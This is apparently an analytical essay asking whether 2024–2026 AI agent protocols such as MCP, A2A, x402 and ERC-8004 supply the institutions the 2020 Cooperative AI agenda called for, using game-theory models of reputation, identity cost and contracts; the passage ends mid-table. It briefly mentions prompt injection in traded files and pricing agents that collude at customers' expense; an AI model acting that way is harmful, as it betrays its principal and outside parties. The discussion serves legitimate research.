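# Agent Protocols and Cooperative Institutions: Did Industry Standards Build What the 2020 Cooperative AI Agenda Asked For?

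## Background: the 2020 agenda on institutions and the standards of 2024 and 2025

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or buying things, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Its counterparty is the person, business or other agent it deals with. When agents of different principals deal with each other, they face an old problem of trade between strangers. Both sides can gain from a deal, but each can often gain more by cheating. Human societies handle this problem with institutions, which economists define broadly as systems of norms, rules or beliefs that govern how members of a group interact. Examples include contract law and the habit of reading a seller's reviews before buying.

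In 2020 a group of researchers argued, under the name Cooperative AI, that AI research should help build institutions of this kind for people and machines. Companies began publishing protocols for AI agents in November 2024. A protocol is a published set of rules for how software systems exchange messages. Agent protocols cover tasks such as how an agent reaches a tool or another agent, identifies itself, and pays. Their publishers mostly described them in terms of products and integration, so it takes analysis to determine whether they amount to the institutions the researchers wanted.

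### A $20 translation

A company's agent might need a product manual in Portuguese and agree to pay $20 to a translation agent that nobody at the company has heard of. If the translation is worth $30 to the company and costs the seller $8 to produce, a completed trade leaves the company $10 ahead and the seller $12 ahead. If the company takes the translation without paying, it gains $30 and the seller loses $8. If the seller takes the money and sends nothing, it gains $20 and the company loses $20. If both cheat, there is no trade and neither gains anything. Each side therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

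The company also faces subtler risks than theft. Nobody there reads Portuguese, so a bad translation may go unnoticed until customers complain. The manual may describe an unreleased product, and the seller could keep a copy. The returned file could contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions. The seller might be an operator that the company blocked last month, now using a new name and ratings it wrote itself.

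The seller also faces risks. If the buying agent had no authority to spend, the company may disown the order. The company could also falsely report good work as defective to get a refund, or threaten a bad review to get a discount. The manual could contain a prompt injection too. $20 is too little for either side to sue over, so any protection has to be cheap and mostly automatic.

### What the 2020 agenda asked for

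Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, divided the obstacles to cooperation into four problems. The first is understanding. People who would gladly work together may fail to do so because one does not know what the other wants. The second is communication, which works well where interests agree. If two hunters both do best by hunting a stag together, and a lone stag hunter does worst, then saying "stag" is enough, because the speaker has no reason to lie. Where interests conflict, the listener may have good reason to ignore the speaker. The third is commitment, the difficulty of making a promise or threat believable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players already know everything relevant, so more talk does not help, but a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve the problem. The fourth is institutions, the social structure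 that often makes understanding, communication and commitment possible. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

The 2020 Cooperative AI agenda addresses the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between principals whose interests all count. It leaves the "vertical" problem of whether an agent serves its own principal faithfully to research on AI alignment.

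"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes institutions as mainly doing two things: helping parties coordinate and aligning incentives to remove social dilemmas. Institutions can also reduce how much agents have to reason, since an agent that can rely on a rule need not model every stranger from scratch. They range from informal to formal. A convention, such as driving on the right, holds because everyone expects it. A norm adds social rewards and punishments. At the formal end, a society assigns roles, powers and resources. In one of the paper's examples, users of a file-sharing network may begin by refusing to share with people who share nothing, and later the network's own software enforces that norm by slowing those people down automatically. This example is about the most direct case for thinking that a protocol could be an institution.

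Decentralised institutions have no central authority that everyone trusts. Norms are the main kind, and much of the research that Dafoe and colleagues review treats them as equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no one gains by being the only one to change. They wanted algorithms that predict which norms will work well, and a better understanding of how mixed groups of people and machines enforce them. They also include bargaining among decentralised institutions, and count a platform on which agents negotiate as an institution itself. Such a platform needs formal specifications, methods that agents can compute in reasonable time, and some assurance that the resulting deals are good for the parties as a group. A shared message format partly meets the need for formal specifications but does little for the other two.

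In centralised institutions, an authority shapes the rules. Voting is the familiar example, and it has many theoretical limits. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that, in general, no non-dictatorial voting rule can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. Mechanism design, which is closer to the translation deal, is the study of how to write rules under which self-interested parties do best by telling the truth. Suppose the company invites sealed offers from several translation agents, gives the job to the cheapest and pays it the second-lowest price asked. An agent's offer then determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so it has no reason to misstate its costs. Results like this depend on strong assumptions, including that money can change hands and that each party values an outcome at its worth to that party plus or minus the payment.

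The 2020 agenda has a separate section on trust and reputation systems. An agent can use its reputation as collateral. For example, a translation agent with thousands of good ratings would put that reputation at risk by cheating a client out of $20, while a newcomer has no reputation to lose. Dafoe and colleagues cite eBay and Amazon as working examples of reputation systems. They add that a central authority can often improve such systems, and that researchers still know too little about which designs work better.

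Reputation also appears earlier in their paper as a commitment device, meaning anything that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. Contracts, trusted hardware and delegation to a third party are other examples. They were also interested in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that move money when set conditions are met, because these can bind the parties without a central enforcer. The third and fourth problems therefore overlap, and an escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, belongs to both.

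In the agenda, Dafoe and colleagues warn that people who cooperate well may do so at the expense of everyone outside the group. They mention criminals who rely on cryptocurrencies and reputation systems, and bidders who rig an auction. They also cite work in economics and law on pricing algorithms that might collude without communicating. Their other worry is coercion, since whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Coercion is hard to remove because punishment often holds cooperation together.

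The 2020 agenda's working hypothesis was that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative ability tend to raise welfare overall. Part of the reasoning is that gains in coercive skill roughly cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Because the hypothesis depends heavily on gains being broadly distributed, it gives little reason to expect that a protocol only large firms can afford to join would raise overall welfare.

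### Nine pieces of infrastructure

A research agenda about norms and mechanisms is hard to compare with a technical specification. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers categories that are easier to compare with one. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. The paper likens this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which change what happens when drivers meet, whereas driver training changes the driver. It sorts the infrastructure by function: attribution ties actions and information to particular agents or people, interaction shapes dealings as they happen, and response deals with harm afterwards.

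| Function | Item | What it does | A limit that Chan and colleagues note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company, though not necessarily in public | Requires personal data and erodes anonymity |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Some claims are beyond anyone's power to verify, and certifiers can be careless |
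| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify one running copy of an agent and point to its credentials | Thieves can steal IDs, and attackers can use them to pick targets |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agent traffic apart from other traffic | Do little if few agents use them |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Let a user or another party step in before an agent acts | People ignore frequent alerts and trust automated systems too readily |
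| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents rules and systems for exchanging messages | Spam, scams and self-spreading malicious prompts can use the same route |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents, for example through escrow | Smart contracts need reliable data about the outside world, and a deal can hurt outsiders |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm and passes them to someone who can act | Anonymous agents leave little to investigate, and false reports can swamp the system |
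| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent has done | Some harm is permanent, and easy reversal makes people careless |

Chan and colleagues illustrate the limits of certification with TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy practices of websites. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A standard that includes certificates for agents could still leave the company in the example worse informed than before.

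The nine items only partly overlap with the 2020 agenda. Chan and colleagues think communication protocols and commitment devices matter most for cooperation problems between agents. They see oversight layers and rollbacks as most useful against misuse or misalignment, which is largely the vertical problem in the 2020 agenda's terms. Identity binding and agent IDs help with both. The list does not include voting, mechanism design, payment or reputation, although escrow counts as a commitment device. Reputation comes up only in passing, for instance in a question about whether agent IDs need a reviewing system alongside them. A fair test of the industry standards therefore needs to cover the nine items plus reputation, and to consider that the agenda also called for ways of making joint decisions.

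The two papers have close ties. Chan and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* article by several of the Cooperative AI researchers, including Gillian Hadfield, who is also a senior author of their own paper. They also cite two of the industry protocols as existing examples. Their checklist therefore partly describes what companies had already begun to build, so a standard that matches it does not show that the paper predicted the standard.

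Both groups worried about timing. Dafoe and colleagues argued for starting early because cooperation depends on established vocabularies, precedents and protocols, and society could lock in bad ones by accident. Chan and colleagues gave an example from the history of the internet. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share routes for traffic, but its common form cannot verify those routes. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home sent out faulty routing information and brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

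### The standards

The main industry standards appeared within eleven months. The first was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI systems to data and tools (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented Google's protocol as a complement to MCP that connects agents to each other.

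Most of the other standards concern payments. Mastercard (2025) and Visa (2025) adapted card payments to purchases by agents. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) described a scheme from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that uses stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value level with an ordinary currency. Google followed with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins* (Weiss, 2025) described it as a way for different AI apps to send and receive money.

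The exception is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It says that A2A works within organisational boundaries and assumes trust between the two agents, and it proposes to add what agents that are strangers to each other would need. Of all the standards, it comes closest in its stated aim to the 2020 agenda's section on trust and reputation.

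| Date | Standard | Publisher | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | MCP | Anthropic | Connects AI systems to data sources and tools |
| 9 April 2025 | A2A | Google | Lets agents advertise their skills and pass tasks to each other |
| 29 April 2025 | Agent Pay | Mastercard | Gives agents payment tokens for making purchases |
| 6 May 2025 | x402 | Coinbase | Builds payment into ordinary web requests |
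| 13 August 2025 | ERC-8004 (draft) | De Rossi and colleagues | Sets up public registries for agents' identity, reputation and the checking of their work |
| 16 September 2025 | AP2 | Google | Secures purchases by agents, as an extension of A2A |
| 14 October 2025 | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Helps merchants tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots |

The companies that wrote several of these protocols have since handed them to outside organizations. Google announced in June 2025 that A2A was moving to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). AP2's official site now records a donation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) opened a separate foundation for x402, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard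 and Google. By then the protocol covered traditional cards as well as stablecoins. In June 2026 Mastercard (2026) had launched a second scheme, for services that agents buy from businesses and from each other, down to very small sums. The translation deal is roughly this kind of purchase.

### Two questions

Do these standards supply the functions that the researchers described? Did commercial design leave out properties that the researchers wanted for safety and cooperation? In the translation deal, the first question covers practical matters, such as whether the company can learn who is behind the seller and whether anyone holds the $20 until the file arrives. The second also covers those outside the deal, such as sellers that cannot get into the system and customers who rely on a faulty manual.

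Chan and colleagues give some reasons to expect that industry standards cover the agenda unevenly. They see a market incentive to build commitment devices, because these make deals possible. They expect resistance to rollbacks, since merchants cannot plan around sales that may be reversed, and they note that incident reports can embarrass the companies that file them. They think accountability for incidents will likely need some government intervention. If they are right, most gaps in the commercial standards should fall under "response".

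Neither question is about whether the 2020 agenda influenced the standards. A function the agenda called for could exist for other reasons. Escrow, customer ratings and refunds are all older than Cooperative AI, and an engineer who had never heard of the field could have copied them from any online marketplace. Showing influence would require other evidence, such as a citation in a design document or a researcher on a standards committee. The company in the example would have little reason to care about influence, since escrow protects its $20 equally well wherever the idea came from.

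## Theory of the conditions for cooperation between self-interested agents

The translation deal has different stakes for buyer and seller, which makes the arithmetic awkward. A symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to work with. Two agents each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or cheat (game theorists say "defect"). Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs in a benchmark of how AI agents play such games:

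| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff from cheating | 3 | 1 |

Cheating gives an agent exactly 1 more in either column, so both agents cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Other payoffs ranked in the same order create the same dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains. An agent must get the most from cheating a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual cheating, and the least from cooperating with a cheater. The sizes of the gaps between these payoffs start to matter once cheating could lose an agent future cooperation.

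### Why talk fails and a conditional promise works

Suppose the agents can talk first, and one says "I will cooperate". The message doesn't change the payoffs. The listener does best by cheating whether or not it believes the message, because cheating earns it 3 if the speaker cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the speaker cheats. The speaker wants the listener to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so an honest agent and a cheat would send the same message. A third party that recommends moves but cannot enforce them doesn't help either.

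A binding promise can fail too. If the first agent binds itself to cooperate no matter what, the second gets 3 by cheating and only 2 by cooperating, so it cheats. The 2020 agenda's conditional promise, to cooperate if and only if the other does, works because the second agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. Dafoe and colleagues point out that conditional promises are usually much harder for one party to construct alone than unconditional ones. Something has to observe what the other side did and make the response depend on it. The mechanisms below do this in different ways.

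### Repeated dealing

The oldest way to get self-interested agents to cooperate is to have them interact repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another round, and that both agents follow the grim trigger rule, under which they cooperate until someone cheats and then cheat forever.

An agent that stays honest expects 2 in each round, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that honesty is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the two choices break even at δ = 1/2, where the agent expects exactly one later round. At δ = 0.8 it expects four, and honesty earns 10 in total against 7 for cheating.

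The threat needs no outside enforcer, because cheating is the best reply to an agent that will cheat forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash noted in comments on a 1950 experiment that this rule is an equilibrium when play has no fixed end. If both agents know which round is the last, no later punishment can deter cheating in it. Both will therefore cheat in that round whatever happened earlier, so the threat can't deter cheating in the round before it either, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

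The threshold also rises with the payoff from cheating. If the payoff from cheating a cooperator were 4 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 2/3. A seller that expects just enough future business to stay honest on small jobs may therefore still cheat on a big one.

The company with the Portuguese manual may never hire the same translator twice, but someone other than the victim can punish a cheat. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analyses a community in which the next trader to meet a cheat cheats it in return, and the matter ends there. With the payoffs above, the cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round (it gets 0 instead of 2), so honesty is at least as good as cheating if 2δ ≥ 1. The threshold is again one-half, even if no two traders ever meet twice. This works only if the next trader knows what happened.

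### When a new name is cheap

Assume for now that everyone can consult a perfect public record. The record is attached to a name, and a cheat may be able to get a new one. Suppose that traders trust newcomers and that a new identity costs c. Cheating gains 1 today. With probability δ there is another round, for which the cheat must buy a new identity, so the expected cost of cheating is δc. A trader does at least as well by staying honest only if c ≥ 1/δ, which is 1.25 when δ = 0.8. More generally, c must be at least the one-round gain divided by the probability of another round. If identities are free, cheating is profitable for every value of δ.

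In the translation deal, a seller that takes the money and sends nothing gains $8 over honest trade ($20 instead of $12). At the same δ, a new seller identity would have to cost at least $10. The buyer gains $20 by not paying, so a new buyer identity would have to cost at least $25. A $25 identity is a problem for an honest company that wants a single translation, because the deal is worth only $10 to it.

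Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found the same problem with entry fees in general. In one of their examples, a tenth of the participants leave after each round, and rich participants care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. By the rule above, a fee that deters the rich from cheating has to exceed 111 units. The average stay is ten rounds, and full cooperation over that time is worth only 10 units more than mutual cheating, so the poor stay out. Sharing the fees among existing members would make them a pure transfer, but it would also encourage people to stay just to collect them, and anyone who expected a short stay would still lose.

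The alternative is to let newcomers in free and treat them badly, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats, getting 3 while the newcomer gets 0. A veteran who cheats outside this arrangement and returns under a new name faces the same treatment as any newcomer. At δ = 0.8, with a large population and few mistakes, veterans cheat newcomers about 69% of the time under their formula. Milder versions exist in real markets. Sellers on eBay would wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among traders of *Magic* cards the person without a reputation sent first.

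Dues are wasteful, because the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2. If a share α of participants leaves each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of the gains from cooperation, or about 11% at α = 0.2. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better when names are free, the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. To deter cheating, a veteran's position has to be worth more than a newcomer's, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Starting newcomers on tiny deals wastes more, since nobody receives the value they forgo. If people never made mistakes, a rule that everybody cheats forever after the first offence anywhere would protect honest newcomers completely, but when mistakes happen, one accidental offence would end all cooperation under that rule.

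Friedman and Resnick's remedy is an identifier that each person can get only once for a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members can verify the signature, and the intermediary cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom (though it might guess from the timing). People can still use ordinary identifiers, but nobody trusts those. This restores nearly full cooperation without an entry fee or a public real name, but the intermediary must be able to tell people apart. For software agents, which anyone can copy, that presumably means tying the identifier to a principal.

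Assuming that a record shows what actually happened is also generous. Most ratings are only reports, and cheap names make it easier to mount a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to distort a rating, vote or count. A translation agent could hire itself a hundred times under different names to appear experienced. The relevant c is therefore the full cost of creating a trusted record, which may be far more or far less than the price of registering.

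### A judge who keeps records

Honest reports do not write themselves either. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was deserved, apparently because they feared getting some in return. The model in Milgrom and colleagues deals with this problem. They imagined traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing of anyone else's dealings. With no further institution, everyone always cheats. They then added a judge, inspired by the "law merchant" of medieval Europe, a body of commercial law that merchants are supposed to have run for themselves. Each round goes as follows:

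1. Before trading, each trader may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may complain, at a cost, but only after having made the inquiry in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force it to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

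Traders deal honestly only if both have inquired and neither has an unpaid judgment. The rule in step 3 gives them a reason to inquire. Traders would otherwise be tempted to skip checking a stranger's past, because the check mostly benefits other people by deterring the stranger from cheating them. Under the rule, a trader who skips the check loses the right to complain, and the other side cheats.

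For the system to work, damages must cost the cheat at least what it gained and be large enough to make complaining worthwhile for the victim. They must also cost less than the cheat's future trade is worth, or it will leave rather than pay. With the payoffs used here, δ = 0.8 and an inquiry that costs 0.25, future honest trade is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 units more than no trade. Damages that cost the cheat between 1 and 3 units therefore work, provided they also cover the victim's cost of complaining.

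Honest trade can survive bad conditions in this model. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, an inquiry takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages is lost in transfer. Traders still stay honest at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Because nobody cheats in equilibrium, they pay only for inquiries, not for complaints or damages. This is encouraging for $20 deals, where a dispute can cost more than the job.

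A corrupt judge is harder to handle. The judge might threaten to report a clean trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail if traders expect one payment to lead to endless demands, because they then refuse to pay and the judge only loses a customer. They thought the hardest case was a trader who really had cheated and pays the judge to hide it, and they did not solve it. Any private registry that earns its fees from the sellers it lists would face the same temptation to hide bad records.

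Milgrom and colleagues took the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century, as a main historical example for their model. But Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and foreign merchants could also use town and church courts. By the 1260s the officials in charge of the fairs could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. They also used exclusion. When a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant on the way to the fairs in the 1280s, they threatened to close the fairs to everyone from Artois. The model still shows that records without force *can* support trade between strangers, but the fairs are poor evidence that they ever did so on a large scale.

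### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts can protect two agents that have never dealt with each other before and never will again, because they apply to the current deal, while reputation affects only later ones.

A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan they know in advance. In the game above, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and cheats on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does. If its counterparty delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If its counterparty stays out, the agent loses nothing by delegating. Escrow is close to this in practice, though Friedman and Resnick noted in 2001 that it had significant transaction costs, which are large relative to a $20 job.

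A contract changes the payoffs instead. Say both agents accept that anyone who cheats a cooperator owes it 1.5 units:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 2 | 1.5 |
| Payoff from cheating | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, and any payment above 1 has this effect. No money changes hands when both players cooperate. But both must accept the arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payment must also be worth about as much to the recipient as to the giver, which is usually true of money but not of everything agents might trade.

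Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers four of these mechanisms: a mediator, a contract, repetition with the same partner, and reputation with changing partners. In any game with finitely many players and moves, each mechanism can support an outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the game. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds. A mechanism supports an outcome if it makes that outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of plans from which no player would want to depart at any point, even after someone else already has. For each mechanism, the proof uses the grim trigger or something like it.

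For reputation, the theorem requires traders to know whom a partner cheated as well as how often. Otherwise an agent that punishes a cheat looks like a cheat itself, so no agent will want to punish. In the proof, an agent counts as bad only if it cheats someone in good standing, and checking this may require the whole chain of past dealings. For shorter or simpler histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the threat of punishment need not be credible. An average star rating contains much less information than the stronger result uses.

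The theorem also does not rule out the bad outcome, since under all four mechanisms it is still an equilibrium for everyone to cheat and reject any contract on offer. An agent gains nothing by accepting a contract alone if it expects the others to refuse, and honesty earns it 0 instead of 1 if it expects everyone to cheat in every round. Such institutions make cooperation possible, but agents need some other reason to expect it. Agents that want a contract must also agree on which one. Tewolde and colleagues therefore had each agent in their experiments propose terms and then held a vote, because many similar proposals would have created another coordination problem.

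The theorem also applies to collusion, which the 2020 agenda warned about. In one of the four games in *CoopEval*, two sellers undercut each other until their prices reach the minimum. The cooperative outcome is for both to keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

### What a working system needs

These models all assume that someone can tell whether an agent cheated. The judge in the law merchant model is always correct, and a contract needs a verifiable fact to trigger payment. None of the models fits well when an agent delivers a bad translation that nobody at the company can read. Theory also cannot supply the numbers that determine whether a condition holds, such as what a false identity costs or how often agents return to the same market.

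Theory also cannot show how real agents behave. In the experiment that prompted Nash's comments, two people played a Prisoner's Dilemma one hundred times and did not cheat in every round, although they should have according to the unravelling argument. Nash thought this was because people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. AI agents may depart from theory in other ways, and Tewolde and colleagues found that mechanisms that their theorem treats alike worked very differently in practice.

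The models give a list of properties to look for in a standard, but few deals need all of them. An enforceable contract can protect a single deal between strangers without any record of their past behavior, and two firms that trade every week may need neither a contract nor a judge. A small deal between strangers, though, depends more on the remaining properties if one is missing.

- Costly or lasting identity, so that a cheat cannot return as a trusted newcomer for less than it gained.
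- Records tied to real dealings, with enough detail to tell a cheat from someone who refused to deal with one.
- Enforceable transfers, so that payments, refunds and damages go through even when the losing side would rather keep the money.
- Sanctions that cost a cheat more than it gained, and that other agents have a reason to carry out.
- A way to agree on terms, including which mediator, contract or set of rules applies.

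## Documentary evidence on whether the standards were planned as institutions

An institution can have these properties without anyone planning it. Dafoe and colleagues counted norms as institutions, and a norm can emerge when many parties adjust to each other. An engineer who only meant to save customers integration work could therefore have built part of a cooperative institution, and the 2020 agenda gives no reason to discount it for being unplanned.

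Plans still matter, because designers who have cheats and strangers in mind are more likely to provide for them. The history also shows how much credit the researchers deserve for foresight and how much for influence. They showed foresight if they described a need before others ran into it, but they had influence only if their work changed what others built.

Evidence of influence can appear in stated purposes, citations, the careers of the people involved, and revisions made in response to criticism. A standard counts here as "independent" if its publishers set out to solve a different problem than the researchers did, "parallel" if they worked on the same problem without documented influence from the research, and "influenced" if documents show that the researchers or their work shaped it. A lack of documentation does not rule out influence, because engineers don't list everything they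 have read.

### What the publishers set out to build

MCP had the narrowest purpose. Anthropic wanted to help models "produce better, more relevant responses", but every data source needed its own connector. The first ready-made connectors were for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. A company that installs one is mostly connecting its own assistant to its own files, so there is no counterparty to distrust.

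A2A dealt with agents from different vendors, but the launch post mostly described them working for one customer. Surapaneni and colleagues promised higher productivity and lower long-term costs. In their main example, a hiring manager's agent asks other agents to find candidates, and another agent later helps with background checks. In 2026 Surapaneni told a reporter that the original hypothesis was that customers were buying agents from several providers and needed them to work together, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. That is a communication problem between parties with the same goal. One launch partner, the payments company Supertab, expected that agents would eventually "pay for, charge for, and exchange services".

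*x402*, a white paper by Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), aims to take people out of the payment process. It promises payments that settle in about 200 milliseconds, "eliminating chargebacks and disputes". A chargeback is a card payment that the bank reverses after the buyer complains, and the white paper lists it as a risk that lasts up to 120 days. That risk falls on the seller, while for a company that has paid $20 and received no translation, a chargeback may be the only remedy. Buyers and sellers can still disagree about what was bought when payment is final, but they have one less procedure for settling the disagreement. Chan and colleagues included rollbacks in their list of agent infrastructure, so this design conflicts with one of their proposals. The white paper doesn't mention their work and treats final payment as a benefit to sellers.

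Of the four standards, only ERC-8004 was plainly planned as an institution. De Rossi and colleagues wrote it for agents "without pre‑existing trust", and wanted protection to increase with the stakes, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis. They credited the Web3 industry (companies that build services on blockchains) rather than Cooperative AI, saying that they were building on approaches the industry was already trying out.

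### Citations, people and revisions

The launch documents of all four standards cite no research on cooperation. Surapaneni and colleagues named the web standards that A2A uses, and De Rossi and colleagues cited formats for web addresses and blockchain accounts. This is weak evidence that cooperation research had no influence, because specifications usually cite what a programmer has to follow, not what inspired the design. But a specification can also credit its inspiration. Bryan (2025) wrote in the abstract of *ERC-8107*, another Ethereum draft on trust between agents, that its trust levels came from OpenPGP's web of trust, in which people vouch for each other's encryption keys.

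The people involved don't provide a link between the standards and the 2020 agenda either. A connection is most plausible at Google, since most of the eight people who wrote the agenda worked at DeepMind, then Google's sister company and now part of Google, and could have talked to the A2A team. But the A2A launch post, written by four people in product management, engineering and partnerships, credits "Google's internal expertise in scaling agentic systems" and problems they had seen among customers. None of the twelve people De Rossi and colleagues thanked for technical feedback on ERC-8004 wrote the 2020 agenda; most were from blockchain companies and the Ethereum Foundation.

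De Rossi and colleagues revised ERC-8004 after criticism, but the critics in the public thread were mainly developers. The first draft kept ratings off the blockchain, so programs running there could not act on them. When several developers objected, De Rossi and colleagues replied that nobody would base trust on a single rating and asked for examples of where having ratings on the blockchain would help. In the later text, the registry stores each score on the blockchain. Other commenters thought a single overall score was dangerous. One argued that trust is "a vector from Alice to Bob", which varies with the pair and the kind of work. The later text lets a program average only the ratings from reviewers it has chosen.

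Two other questions in the thread concerned the conditions for cooperation between strangers. One developer asked whether registration should require a deposit, which would make a new identity costly. An author answered the developer's other points but not this one, and the later text requires no deposit. Another developer asked how escrow would work. The authors said payments were outside the standard. They had considered requiring proof of payment with each rating but decided not to, partly because some services are free and some payments happen elsewhere.

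The later text acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate an agent's reputation and leaves others to build systems that filter reviewers. It also drops the first draft's requirement that reviewers register. The revisions made the record more useful to other programs but did little to make it harder to fake.

Nobody designed MCP to establish trust between clients and servers with no prior relationship, but within a year its maintainers had to work on it, which is roughly how an unplanned institution would grow. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) recounts an October 2025 talk on the problem by Paul Carleton, a core maintainer at Anthropic. Developers normally register an application in advance with each service it will use, which establishes some trust. MCP lets unfamiliar clients and servers connect on the spot, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting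 access. The maintainers' proposed fixes included registries of trusted software and tests of whether software follows the standard.

### Research that reached a standards body

The clearest link between research and standards work concerns identity. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024), one of them from the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposed that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, should have an ID. Other parties could use the ID to look up information about the system before dealing with it. They thought IDs were most warranted for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people.

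ERC-8004 appeared fourteen months later and also gives agents IDs, but this doesn't show that its authors had adopted the idea. Its later text takes the IDs from the Ethereum standard for non-fungible tokens, the technology behind digital collectibles, so that owners can transfer their agents. These tradable tokens for registered agents have little in common with IDs for chat sessions apart from the name.

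Tobin South's work is better documented. In January 2025 South and others published *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which proposed extending two existing protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, to agents. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is. The extension would let an agent show who authorized it and let a user set one policy for many agents.

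South then took the subject to the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* lists South among the eleven people who proposed a community group on AI identity there. South became one of the group's three co-chairs, alongside people from Amazon Web Services and the security company SGNL. In April 2025 South began preparing the foundation's white paper with the group and a Stanford project on loyal agents. The foundation released the paper that October as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues). In March 2026 a subgroup used this work in its answer to a US government consultation on securing agents (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026).

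White papers are not binding, and finished standards have been slower to appear. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through a chain of agents. If one agent delegates to a second, and the second to a third, the services they use have no common way to check that a person authorised the last step. The research that fed into standards work this way is also mostly about the relation between an agent and its own principal. There is no comparable documentary trail linking the 2020 agenda's work on norms, bargaining or mechanism design to the standards.

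| Work | Problem its publishers set out to solve | What they credited | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
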